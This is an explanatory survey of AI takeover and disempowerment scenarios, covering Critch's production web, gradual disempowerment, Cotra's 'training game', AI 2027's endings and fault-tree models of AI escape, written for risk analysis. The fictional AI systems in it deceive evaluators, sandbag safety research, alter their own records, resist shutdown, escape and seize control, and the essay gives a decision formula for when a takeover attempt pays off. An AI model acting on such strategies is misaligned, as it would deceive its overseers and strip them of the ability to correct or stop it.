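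Asked why the AI systems all seem to be on the same team, Christiano said they aren't. They compete constantly in ordinary ways, like the marketing systems of two hamburger chains. But many of them could get what they want in a world where people are deluded, so they would tend to push toward that world without necessarily agreeing to.

Wei Dai asked what would stop people from going collectively insane as AI-generated propaganda improved. A filter would have to distinguish a patient attempt to convert someone from a normal conversation about morality. Christiano compared the problem to cybersecurity and thought it might be too hard for civilisation to cope with, though not especially hard in principle. This is a large concession, because people who can't trust their conversations would have trouble agreeing on any of the repairs in the story.

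In Christiano's story, the world goes from "kind of weird" to unrecognisable in about three years. That felt a bit fast to him, and he guessed that the real transition would take between three and thirty years. He thought a slower transition would be much less dangerous, mostly because people would have longer to work on the problem.

### Critch's Production Web

Christiano had written the story months earlier and posted it after seeing a similar one by the AI researcher Andrew Critch. Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) describes several ways humanity could die out without any one person, company or AI system causing it.

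In the first, software companies sell an AI assistant that helps managers run their businesses. It works so well that managers can hand over nearly all their jobs, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies prefer to trade with one another because they make deals faster. Together they cover mining, construction, electricity and manufacturing, so they can eventually operate without outside help. Critch calls this network the production web.

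The companies replace their remaining workers, with generous retirement packages, and sell people plenty of cheap goods. They switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Courts can't do much either, because antitrust policy in the story is based on harm to consumers, and consumers are doing very well. By the time people are certain that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them. The companies gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines don't.

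Critch then retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, engineers automate their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments require detailed reports from the companies. Some countries relax this requirement to attract business, their economies boom, and the stricter countries either follow or lose importance.

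He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. "Agent-agnostic" means that different people, companies or machines can carry out the steps, and "robust" means that the process tends to continue if something disturbs one of them. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. Anyone can lead, and if one of them wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than one member to stay away.

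In the production web, competitive pressure keeps the process going. If a cautious company refuses to automate, its customers go to one that does. Aligning or shutting down a single company may therefore change which companies take part without changing the result. Critch would add rules that reduce the pressure or help companies cooperate. He doesn't think all such processes are bad, and he supports using competition to find better ways of regulating AI.

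He applies the same idea to war. Two countries build AI systems to detect attacks, and each promises total retaliation. In one version the systems retaliate automatically. In the other a human team decides, but this doesn't save anyone, because the team has public orders to retaliate and gets its information from the same faulty detector.

The fastest version, which Critch calls a flash economy, takes little more than a year to reach the point of no return. A company releases free software for automated organisations that negotiate deals and earn a digital currency. Dozens of these organisations are running by day 60. By day 90, many can predict the behaviour of human institutions very reliably, and some run anonymous news sites that release true information at useful moments. By day 150, the organisations have arrangements with almost every major company. They later give people houses, cars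 and yachts, partly to discourage opposition, and many people conclude that humanity has been extremely lucky.

In the second year, three of these organisations begin to cover the Earth with factories that build factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day until its resources run out. At that rate, with unlimited resources, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days. Materials and energy would limit growth much sooner, but Critch doesn't estimate when. He also takes no position on how fast the story could really happen.

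A sympathetic reviewer of the post objected that Critch assumes a large part of the economy will always make the most efficient change. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can turn against automation. I think this objection also weakens the claim that the scenario is robust. The variants show that the ending doesn't depend on whether managers or engineers are automated first. But every variant assumes that faster companies win and governments fail to keep up, and the ending depends mostly on those assumptions.

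### Would aligned companies do the same?

Critch and Christiano disagreed about how much of the problem would remain if AI systems did what their owners wanted. Christiano said that every machine in his own story was misaligned, and that the machines were not trying to help people and failing because of how they interacted. Critch replied that confusion on this point led people to believe, mistakenly, that solving alignment would be technically sufficient to avoid an existential catastrophe.

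A small example shows how Critch could be right. Suppose 1,000 companies each have an AI system that faithfully serves its shareholders. Each company can use a process that earns its shareholders 10 but does 20 worth of damage, spread evenly over the shareholders of all 1,000 companies. A single company that uses the process gains 10 for its shareholders and costs them 0.02, so a faithful system recommends it. If all the companies use it, each group of shareholders gains 10 and loses 20, even though no AI system has disobeyed.

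However, a faithful and intelligent system would also foresee this. It would tell its shareholders that they were on course to lose 10, and it could help them negotiate a ban and check that others were complying. People with thousands of such advisers should be better able to cooperate than people are today. They might still fail, because a ban needs nearly everyone to join and staying out is profitable. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much aligned AI would help with politics.

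Critch's stories don't settle this, because the companies in them are misaligned too. Their true objectives are large, opaque networks trained to produce good business results, and people eventually learn that those objectives conflict with human survival. To test his claim, he would need a story in which the farmland disappears even though each system cares about what its owners would want on reflection.

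Another reviewer, who described his opinion as similar to Christiano's, accepted that some important problems have nothing to do with the goals of particular systems, but he thought the biggest problems did and that the post distracted from them. Critch considers work on both kinds of problem valuable and arguably necessary. That seems right to me for the stories as he tells them, because either better-aligned companies or much weaker competition would make the ending a lot less likely.

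### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) go further than Critch in explaining why institutions might stop serving people. They cite both him and Christiano, but they start by asking why economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do today.

Economies and governments serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. "Gradual Disempowerment" argues that a less visible reason matters more, which is that these systems need people in order to function. We take this need for granted because every society so far has had it, but AI could remove it.

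Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people get that money by working. Wages have stayed at about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI systems do the work more cheaply, money will stop going mainly to workers, and companies will have less reason to make what people want. This change could begin before AI can do the work, because students and employers won't invest in skills they expect AI to replace, which makes replacement more likely. In one simple model, wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse before it is complete, so wages would be a poor warning sign.

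Kulveit and his colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may live well while their share of economic power shrinks. Suppose an economy grows from 100 to 2,000 while people's spending grows from 70 to 140. People are twice as rich, but they direct 7% of the economy, down from 70%. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and materials, and people struggle to afford necessities in an apparently wealthy world.

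Culture has also depended on people, because until now every idea has needed living human beings to carry it. Ideas compete to spread, and some are harmful, but a belief that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems would weaken this limit because they can create and pass on ideas themselves. The paper gives a small early example in Sydney, the erratic personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became part of later training data, and people found that a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could reproduce it easily.

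Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator needs guards who will follow orders, and those guards have families. Governments that live mainly on oil revenue depend less on their citizens' taxes, so they can more easily ignore them. A government with AI-run industries, police and armies would depend on its citizens even less. People might still vote, but politicians might rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean.

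The authors think that relying on the state to protect people from a harmful economy could just move the problem. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy food again, but they now depend on a state that no longer depends on them. A government that polices AI-made culture also gains power over what its citizens believe. Companies can use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Influence passes easily between the economy, culture and the state, and it does not inherently favour human interests.

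All of this could happen without any AI system seeking power. Each may do exactly what its user asks, while companies, governments and individuals follow their own incentives. Like Critch, Kulveit and his colleagues believe that methods for aligning individual AI systems are not enough. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Their suggestions include limits on what AI systems may own or decide, taxes on AI revenue, and faster democratic procedures. But most limits would cost money, and the more they cost, the harder companies and countries would try to get around them.

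*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) compares this work to Bales's account of domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement. Relative disempowerment is close to his disenfranchisement, and absolute disempowerment is close to his incapacitation. However, it would not always be an AI takeover, because society could end up not being steered toward anyone's goals.

The most serious gap in the theory is that it doesn't yet include a way to recognise the process. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), which applies the idea to armed forces, calls for a formal framework that clearly defines the process. Kulveit and his colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces them, or where the tipping points are. They propose measures such as AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate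 decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of new laws. But without agreed thresholds, people could interpret the same figures as progress or as loss of control.

In 2024 Critch gave a personal estimate of a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. He placed most of that probability on a process taking place between 2030 and 2040. Kulveit and colleagues quote his figure but don't give their own.

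### Decisive and accumulative risks

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh places these scenarios in a broader category, accumulative risks, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken society until some further shock brings it down. She contrasts them with decisive risks, in which an abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligence causes the catastrophe. In her "perfect storm" scenario, the smaller harms include manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights, none of which would be an existential catastrophe by itself.

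Suppose several harms each reduce a country's ability to cope with emergencies, until a cyberattack that it would have survived ten years earlier causes a collapse. An investigator who looked only at the last event would blame the cyberattack and miss the harms that had weakened the country. Christiano's second part describes a similar collapse, except that some of the AI systems have been waiting for the crisis. Kulveit and his colleagues argue that people could lose their influence without any crisis, while everything kept running smoothly.

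*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the economic version as a causal chain in which AI systems with general capabilities displace human labour, and people lose their autonomy and eventually the means to survive. Most people want AI to have general capabilities because they are useful, so much of the protection would have to come later in the chain, from managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are still met. These measures would help only if institutions remained willing to carry them out, and Kulveit and his colleagues give reasons to doubt that they would.

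### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group leave out much of what societies do when a technology threatens them. He accepts that their scenarios include feedback, but it always makes the danger worse, and he sees no good reason to ignore feedback that would slow or reverse it.

People's beliefs about what is happening can change what happens. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, a widespread belief that AI will disempower people could lead to strikes, new laws or political movements long before the belief comes true. Jedlička mentions the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters who demanded limits on AI during their 2023 dispute. He also expects some people to react against systems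 that seem to restrict their freedom, while others grow attached to AI companions and defend them. These two groups could come into serious conflict.

Countries would also differ. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese government controls companies more tightly. Jedlička therefore doubts that disempowerment would be as uniform as Kulveit and his colleagues suggest when they call it global and permanent. He proposes the term "social singularity" for a break in social life caused by the expected arrival of very advanced AI, possibly before the technology exists. Such a break might stop or redirect AI development, or entrench it if governments crushed the opposition.

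No one seems to have published a reply yet, but the 2025 paper contains a partial one. It considers whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it, and argues that companies would use their wealth to shape policy and opinion, competitors would displace those who held back, and AI-run security forces could break up protests before they became effective. Jedlička is aware of the argument about security forces but thinks the paper gives it too little attention, given how much the paper's case depends on it.

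His historical examples are better evidence that people will resist than that they will succeed. He concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. More importantly, past protesters usually had something that their opponents needed. Screenwriters had leverage when they stopped work because studios still wanted scripts, and soldiers had it when they refused to fire because the government had no other army. Kulveit and his colleagues expect AI to remove this kind of leverage.

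Resistance would therefore be most likely to succeed early, while companies and governments still need people. Whether people resist that early depends on how visible the danger is, and both Christiano's stories and Kulveit's model of wages give reasons to expect that life will still look good at that point. Jedlička acknowledges that he hasn't specified under what conditions his mechanisms would be decisive. His criticism is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would be smooth or inevitable, but it doesn't establish how often resistance would succeed.

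## What happens in the step-by-step stories set inside AI companies?

The staff of an AI company would probably see signs of a coming takeover before anyone else. Four stories published since 2022 take place largely inside such companies and follow a system from its training to its attempt to take power. The stories are interesting in large part because they show what the people there knew and why they carried on.

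### Cotra's easiest path

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Ajeya Cotra asks what would happen if a company built transformative AI by the most straightforward method. By transformative AI, she means AI that brings about a qualitatively different world through an explosion in science and technology. In her story, a company named Magma trains a single model, Alex, to do everything a scientist can do from a computer.

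She argues that AI systems would more likely than not take over if three assumptions hold:

1. Magma races forward. It builds the most powerful models it can, and doesn't pause before they could defeat all of humanity.
2. The training method keeps working. Cotra calls it human feedback on diverse tasks, and she assumes that larger models and harder tasks are enough to produce a system that can do frontier research by itself.
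3. Magma's safety effort is naive. The company works hard on everyday safety but takes only the most basic and obvious precautions against a takeover.

Cotra adopts the first and third assumptions to find out what happens without specific countermeasures, so that people can discuss which countermeasures would help. She doesn't claim that the assumptions are true. The story is also faster and simpler than the way she expected AI to develop. She thought it more likely that many specialised models would improve over many years, though she gave transformative AI more than a 5% chance of arriving within ten years.

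Alex sees a computer screen and produces keystrokes. Magma first trains it to predict what comes next in text and video, then to imitate what people do at a computer. Alex then attempts a huge variety of tasks and receives a reward for each, and Magma adjusts it to earn more. Some rewards come from automatic measures, such as a score in a game, but many come from people judging whether Alex did well. If researchers catch Alex lying, they add similar situations to its training and penalise lying until Alex stops.

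### The training game

By the end of training, Alex understands that it is a machine learning model, how its rewards work, and what its evaluators like, know and overlook. Cotra calls this situational awareness and compares Alex to a student who knows how a professor's politics affect grades. Magma would struggle to hide these facts from Alex because it wants Alex to do AI research well, which requires understanding how companies train models.

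The evaluators sometimes make mistakes, and Alex can learn to recognise those mistakes. Cotra points out that if the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have received more reward for denying that the Earth goes round the Sun. Modern evaluators would have blind spots too. For example, people tend to like quick fixes and underrate rare disasters.

Suppose Alex does 1,000 tasks worth one point each, and the evaluators misjudge ten of them so badly that the honest answer earns nothing. A system that is always honest scores 990, while one that tells the evaluators what they want to hear scores 1,000, so training pushes Alex towards the second approach. If Magma hires better evaluators who make only one such mistake, the scores are 999 and 1,000. The scores become equal only when no recognisable mistakes remain, and even then training doesn't favour the honest system.

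Cotra calls the higher-scoring strategy "playing the training game". Alex always appears safe and helpful, and deceives people when that scores higher. Simple safety measures change what this strategy requires but don't eliminate it. For example, if Magma stages situations in which Alex could get away with something, Alex has a reason to become good at spotting the staged ones.

Some researchers told Cotra that honesty might be an especially simple or natural strategy, so training might settle on it even if it scored slightly less. She wasn't persuaded, and thinks it is dangerous to bet that training will be powerful enough to produce a brilliant scientist but too weak to find a strategy that reliably scores higher. Her argument is a good reason not to rely on training favoring honesty, but it doesn't establish how often training finds higher-scoring strategies. The pressure toward dishonesty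 in the example is also much weaker with one mistake than with ten.

Her argument covers only methods close to those companies already used in 2022. She leaves out feedback on a model's internal reasoning and advanced schemes in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems. She thought these might be safer, but nobody had yet shown they worked on the most capable models.

### From flattery to takeover

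Alex's flattery of its evaluators is not catastrophic in a laboratory, and Cotra notes that students, employees and politicians do much the same. The danger comes when Magma puts hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of Alex to work on real research. The copies think much faster than people and use their discoveries to improve chips, earn money and run more copies. The researchers watching them are soon like someone from 1700 trying to follow a sped-up film of the next three centuries. Because the researchers can no longer judge individual decisions, they reward Alex for crude results such as rising profits.

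At that point, Alex may be able to get more reward by taking control of the rewards. If it cares about a number stored in a data centre, it can seize the data centre. If it cares about what certain people type in, it can coerce them, and if it cares about what they believe, it can show them false records. In each case, it would also have to stop people from retaking control.

An attempt makes sense for Alex when:

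P(success) × value of success + P(failure) × value of failure > value of continuing to obey

With invented values of 100 for success, 0 for failure and 80 for obeying, Alex should try once its chance of success exceeds 80%. If Magma catches an early attempt and penalises it so heavily that failure is worth −100, Alex should wait until its chance exceeds 90%. Cotra argues, without using numbers, that punishing failed attempts would probably select for patience and leave researchers with fewer warning signs. The penalty would give Magma more time, which would be valuable if Magma used it to learn something, but in her story Magma assumes the problem is solved once the bad behaviour stops.

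Alex might not care about reward at all. Training could instead have given it a mix of other motives, just as evolution gave people desires for friendship and prestige rather than a simple desire to spread their genes. Cotra expects most such motives would also lead Alex to take over, since it could pursue them more freely without people in charge. This argument is strongest for what Bales calls broadly-scoped goals, which Cotra has reason to expect because Magma deliberately trains Alex to make long-term plans.

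Cotra accepts that Alex might sincerely want to help people, and that this is more likely than a random goal. But a benevolent Alex would also have had to play the training game to score well, so its record would look the same as that of an Alex with any other goal. Magma therefore couldn't tell from good behaviour which one it had built. Cotra's argument is close to Bostrom's treacherous turn, but it includes an account of how ordinary training might produce the system that makes the turn.

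Better models wouldn't solve the problem either. Making models larger often fixes safety problems because they apply what they learned to new situations more reliably, but in Cotra's story, Alex tries to take over because it applies what it learned very well. Cotra expected optimists and pessimists to keep citing the same evidence for years, since a system that had become safe and one that had learned to pass safety tests would both stop misbehaving.

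### *AI 2027*, month by month

Cotra's story has one company, no government and no calendar. *AI 2027* supplies all that she left out. The company at its centre, OpenBrain, starts out three to nine months ahead of its competitors, and its lead depends on how much each model speeds up its research:

| Date in the story | Model | Speed of progress in algorithms | What people at OpenBrain still do |
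|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 times normal | Break work into small pieces and supervise it |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 times | Manage teams of AI systems |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 times | Help choose which experiments to run |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | About 50 times | Barely follow what is happening |

In AI 2027, Agent-3 automates coding completely. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, which do as much as 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed, but algorithms improve only four times as fast because other parts of the research are slower. AI 2027 assumes that about half of past AI progress came from better algorithms and half from more computing power, so this fourfold gain only roughly doubles the overall pace. Agent-4 automates the research as well, and is better at it than any human. Its 300,000 copies work about 50 times faster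 than people, but much of the time they too are held back, because they don't have enough computing power for experiments.

Meanwhile, spies steal Agent-2 for DeepCent, the leading Chinese project. The theft convinces the US government that it is in an arms race, and by September DeepCent is only two months behind.

OpenBrain's safety team has a problem much like Magma's. During honesty training, Agent-3 appears to lie less often, but nobody can tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying. Its successor, Agent-4, is misaligned. It likes succeeding at tasks and advancing AI research, and it treats the company's rules as a nuisance, much as an ambitious chief executive might treat regulations. It doesn't need to escape, because OpenBrain will let it design the next model, Agent-5, as long as it seems trustworthy. It plans to make Agent-5 loyal to itself.

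Agent-4 gets caught. Agent-3, which helps monitor it, finds that Agent-4 performs better on some safety research when someone adds random noise to its network. That would be odd for an honest system, but it makes sense for one that has been putting some of its ability into doing the work badly. Probes of the network also suggest that Agent-4 often thinks about deception and takeover during unrelated tasks. AI 2027 concedes that in reality such a scheme might well go unnoticed.

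The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4. Company leaders reply that the evidence is circumstantial and that a pause could hand the lead to China. In October a whistleblower gives the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the government responds to the public outcry by setting up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders.

### The vote and the two endings

The two endings diverge when this committee decides whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4. It votes 6–4 to continue in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending, so only two members vote differently.

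In the race ending, OpenBrain retrains Agent-4 a little and the warning signs go away, as Cotra would have predicted. Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to make the world safe for Agent-4, and Agent-5 becomes the trusted adviser of most senior officials. December 2027 is probably the last month when people could plausibly keep control, but they are very optimistic at the time.

In 2028, Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart each persuade their own military to build up AI-run forces. A year later, the two systems arrange a peace treaty and a joint successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to serve all of humanity but serves the two AIs instead. People live in luxury while robots build factories over more and more of the Earth. In mid-2030, about two and a half years after the point of no return, Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

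In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain first cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate. It then brings in several dozen outside experts, who ask isolated earlier versions of the model the same questions. The versions can't coordinate their answers and contradict one another, which gives OpenBrain enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read. Safer-1 makes research only 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. It is still misaligned, but researchers would notice if it started plotting.

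By January 2028, OpenBrain's researchers have built Safer-2, which has the intended goals. OpenBrain has lost its lead because of the delay, so the President arranges for it to buy most of the computing power of five American rivals. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, and people eventually settle the solar system under a federated world government. This ending avoids an AI takeover, but it leaves 10 to 20 executives and officials in charge of the most powerful systems ever built, and a few of them have fantasised about taking over the world.

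The vote is necessary for the better ending but far from sufficient. Within about three months, the researchers must also get Agent-4 to tell lies they can use, build a competitive model whose reasoning they can read, and find a training method that works. If any of these efforts failed, the vote to slow down might only delay the worse ending.

### How the authors wrote it

Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote their scenario one period at a time, starting from the present and asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. They discarded the draft and started again many times. They extrapolated trends in computing power and AI performance, and wrote separate supplements on computing, timelines, the speed of takeoff, AI goals and security. According to *AI 2027*, they also drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis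 in the roles of companies, governments and others.

The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, wrote the race ending first, without aiming at any particular result. It then wrote the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. The project says this was harder because it was trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult situation. The race ending is therefore better evidence of what the project expected, while the slowdown ending mainly describes what would have to go right.

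Neither ending is a recommendation. In July 2026, co-author Thomas Larsen helped present a policy plan that called for an international deal to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

The title of AI 2027 caused some confusion about dates. In November 2025 the authors added a note that they didn't know when anyone would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. When they published the scenario, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their median estimates were somewhat later. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 15% in 2027, 10% in each of the next three years, and less in any later year. Then 2027 is the most likely year, but there is a 50% chance that AGI arrives after 2030.

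### Clymer's two years

The story in *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) begins in early 2025. Models that can operate a computer improve quickly, and their developer uses self-improvement loops to train a far more powerful successor, U3. U3 soon automates research inside the company. Employees worry about its goals and can't make sense of its internal reasoning, but the company largely ignores their concerns because commercial and geopolitical competition is so intense. U3 secretly develops its own goals while continuing to cooperate, and after it becomes superintelligent, it takes covert control of its creators' infrastructure.

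Clymer is a technical AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, according to *Blueprint for AI Armageddon*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that presents the story. U3 has much in common with Agent-4, including thoughts that people can't read. But OpenBrain has already given Agent-4 the job of running its cybersecurity when Agent-4 is only somewhat better than the best humans, and Agent-4 becomes dangerous before it is superintelligent.

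### A system that refuses to go quietly

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-4 lets OpenBrain shut it down. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, written around the start of 2026, explores what might happen if Agent-4 resisted. The other main change is that OpenBrain now has two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind. The story keeps the original dates so that readers can see the effects of these two changes, although it also makes alignment slightly easier and the American government somewhat more competent.

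People get a clear warning when four patients die. A hospital network had asked NeuroMorph's model to update some medication software, and the model removed a safety check to make the software faster. NeuroMorph's researchers discover that the model knew about the risk and didn't mention it. Congress pays for more safety research and requires companies to submit their models for national security tests. NeuroMorph raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 4% to 9%.

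These are sensible reactions, but OpenBrain doesn't slow down. Agent-4 expects its developers to discover its goals, so it prepares to escape. It helps run OpenBrain's cybersecurity and lets the next Chinese theft succeed. In China, it forms an alliance with DeepCent's model, which is also misaligned.

The American government then orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, the model built by Elaris Labs, to examine each other. Elara-3 is aligned and correctly accuses Agent-4 of being misaligned, but Agent-4 has altered its own records and is better at casting suspicion. The experts can't be certain which model is right. The President shuts Agent-4 down anyway, because it is more likely than not to be misaligned. By then copies exist elsewhere, and Agent-4 soon releases itself to the world. It tells dozens of governments that the United States wanted it dead for refusing to serve American dominance, and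 more than a dozen countries begin to use it.

In *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, the crisis ends in a bargain. Agent-4 and its Chinese ally have gained influence over weapons in several countries, but they put their chance of a successful takeover at only 10%. After the United States declines to escalate a military clash, they offer Elara-3 a deal in which people keep the Earth and a quarter of space, and the two misaligned systems divide the rest. Elara-3 and the White House accept. The public hears only about an arms control treaty, which shuts down roughly 90% of the world's AI computing power for a few months.

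Elara-3 gives up a surprisingly large share of space. If it also thought that its side would win nine times out of ten, and cared only about its average share, it should have refused anything below 90%. It accepts 25% because a war would kill huge numbers of people and because it shares their aversion to risking everything. The story acknowledges that the misaligned systems get more than their strength would justify. Their ruthlessness is an advantage in this negotiation because only Elara-3's side cares about the people a war would kill.

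Another objection, from a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog, was that Agent-4 and its ally would have to reveal weapons they need to keep secret to make their threat believable. The reader also wondered why other countries would sign a treaty without knowing how anyone would enforce it. Both objections weaken the ending more than the rest of the story. The earlier events show that a correct decision to shut a system down can come too late.

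The outcome resembles Bales's galactic case, except that people also keep a share of space. It might still count as a takeover by Clarke and Martin's definition, because AI systems negotiated the most consequential decision in history and most people never learned of it.

### What recurs and what varies

In all four stories, an AI system automates research, has goals its developers didn't intend, and seems cooperative for a time. People become less able to check its work just as they come to depend on it, and competition discourages them from stopping. Cotra assumes this competition from the start, while the other stories show particular people giving in to it.

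| Story | What people notice | What they do | What the system does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Possibly a failed attempt to seize power | Punish it and carry on | Waits until it can win |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety research | Make quick fixes and carry on | Designs a successor loyal to itself |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | The same signs | Investigate and shut it down | Lies, but does not escape |
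| Clymer | Unreadable thoughts and doubts about U3's goals | Largely ignore them | Takes covert control of infrastructure |
| Competing AIs | Four deaths, then evidence against Agent-4 | Shut it down after a delay | Spreads abroad and bargains |

The agreement between the stories is weak evidence that events would go this way, because the last one deliberately reuses the characters and calendar of *AI 2027*, and all of them come from people who already took the risk of takeover seriously. The differences are more informative. The two endings of *AI 2027* differ mainly in how people respond to the same warning. In the story of competing systems, even a good response fails to restore full control, because Agent-4 has already had time to make other arrangements.

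### Who knew what, and when

A story with dates and job titles makes it hard for a writer to stay vague about who saw the warning signs. In AI 2027, about 200 OpenBrain employees and 50 American officials know what Agent-2 can do in January 2027, along with some Chinese spies. In September the safety team learns that Agent-4 may be sabotaging its work, but the team has no power to stop the project. The company's leaders could stop it and hear the same evidence, but they are afraid of losing a two-month lead. The public finds out in October, and only because someone leaks a memo.

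A reader can question each of these gaps or try to close it. For example, OpenBrain has promised to show new models to Britain's AI Safety Institute before deployment, but it interprets "deployment" as release to the public. The institute therefore learns nothing about the dangerous models, which OpenBrain uses only internally. If the promise had covered internal use, the British government would have known about these models several months earlier.

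Agent-4's job also gives it a conflict of interest. It runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity, so it would need to report a suspicious transfer, but it has the most to gain from one. This makes the safety team uneasy in *AI 2027*, and in the later story Agent-4 uses the job to escape.

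## How do tree diagrams and maps break a takeover into parts?

Even with two endings, *AI 2027* follows only a few of the ways events could go. Engineers who have to consider many possible accidents at once draw diagrams instead. Jackson and colleagues describe the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study as the first large-scale use of such diagrams to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. Researchers have since tried to draw similar diagrams for an AI takeover.

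### The arithmetic of a fault tree

A fault tree starts from the outcome people want to avoid, known as the top event, and works backwards to its causes. Logic gates connect each event to the events below it. An event above an "and" gate happens only if all the events directly below it do, while any one of them is enough for an "or" gate. For example, a house fire needs fuel, oxygen and a spark, but the spark can come from a cigarette or a faulty wire.

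An "and" gate multiplies conditional probabilities, as in the freight company example:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

For an "or" gate with independent branches, the formula is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

This calculates the chance that no branch happens and subtracts it from 1. "Independent" means that whether one branch happens doesn't change the chance of the others.

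As an invented example, suppose an AI system could escape from its developers by breaking into their network (a 10% chance of success) or by persuading an employee to help (a 20% chance). The chance that neither works is 90% × 80%, or 72%, so the chance of an escape is 28%. Suppose also that an escape leads to a takeover only if nobody can shut down the escaped copies, and that the chance of this is 50%. The chance of a takeover is then 14%.

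An event tree runs in the other direction. It starts from an event such as the escape and branches at each later point where a safeguard could work or fail, so it suits questions about how people might still recover.

### The branches of ASI-PATH

Barrett and Baum call their 2016 model ASI-PATH. Its top event is a global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence that has improved itself. They combine a fault tree with an influence diagram, in which arrows run from a decision, such as setting up a review board, to the events it could make less likely. A catastrophe requires all six of these conditions:

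| Condition | What lies below it in the tree | Interventions attached |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement can produce a superintelligence | No further detail | None |
| Someone builds a "seed" AI that can improve itself | A new design, an emulation of a whole human brain, or another kind | Boards that review risky research |
| Containment fails | A fast or slow takeoff, followed by missing or failed containment | Review boards, human enhancement, confinement, enforcement by other AI systems |
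| Human attempts to make its goals safe fail | Failures of mathematical proof, of training during takeoff, or of other attempts | Encouraging safety research |
| The AI system doesn't make its own goals safe | No further detail | None |
| Nothing deters it from acting unsafely | No further detail | None |

The branch for new designs includes an AI system with roughly human-level general intelligence, one that copies part of the human brain, and one that is below human level at most things but very good at AI research. The last resembles the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues considered more likely in the near term. Brain emulation has its own "and" gate, because someone would have to scan a brain, turn the scan into a digital model and run it.

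Review boards could recommend that a dangerous project stop or lose its funding. Barrett and Baum draw a separate arrow from the boards to each type of seed AI because a board might be better at stopping some types than others. A project to copy parts of the brain might need a large, dedicated team, but if an AI system emerged from a network such as the internet, there might be no project for a board to review.

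The containment branch begins with takeoff, the rise from seed AI to superintelligence. Takeoff can be fast or slow, and both kinds can come from more hardware, better hardware or better software. In the diagram, human enhancement, such as through brain-computer interfaces, is linked only to slow takeoff, since even enhanced people could not keep up with a fast one. After takeoff, a superintelligence might be free because its developers never tried to contain it, though review boards could forbid them from leaving it uncontained. It might also escape. Developers could make escape harder by confining it, for example by limiting it to answering questions, or by having other AI systems police it.

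Barrett and Baum's text is inconsistent about the gate at the top of this branch. They write that containment fails if limits on takeoff fail "or" the containment of the superintelligence fails, but then say that both must fail. The second version makes more sense, because a superintelligence that stays contained hasn't gained a decisive strategic advantage. If each failure had an independent 50% chance, the probability that containment fails would be 25% with an "and" gate and 75% with an "or" gate.

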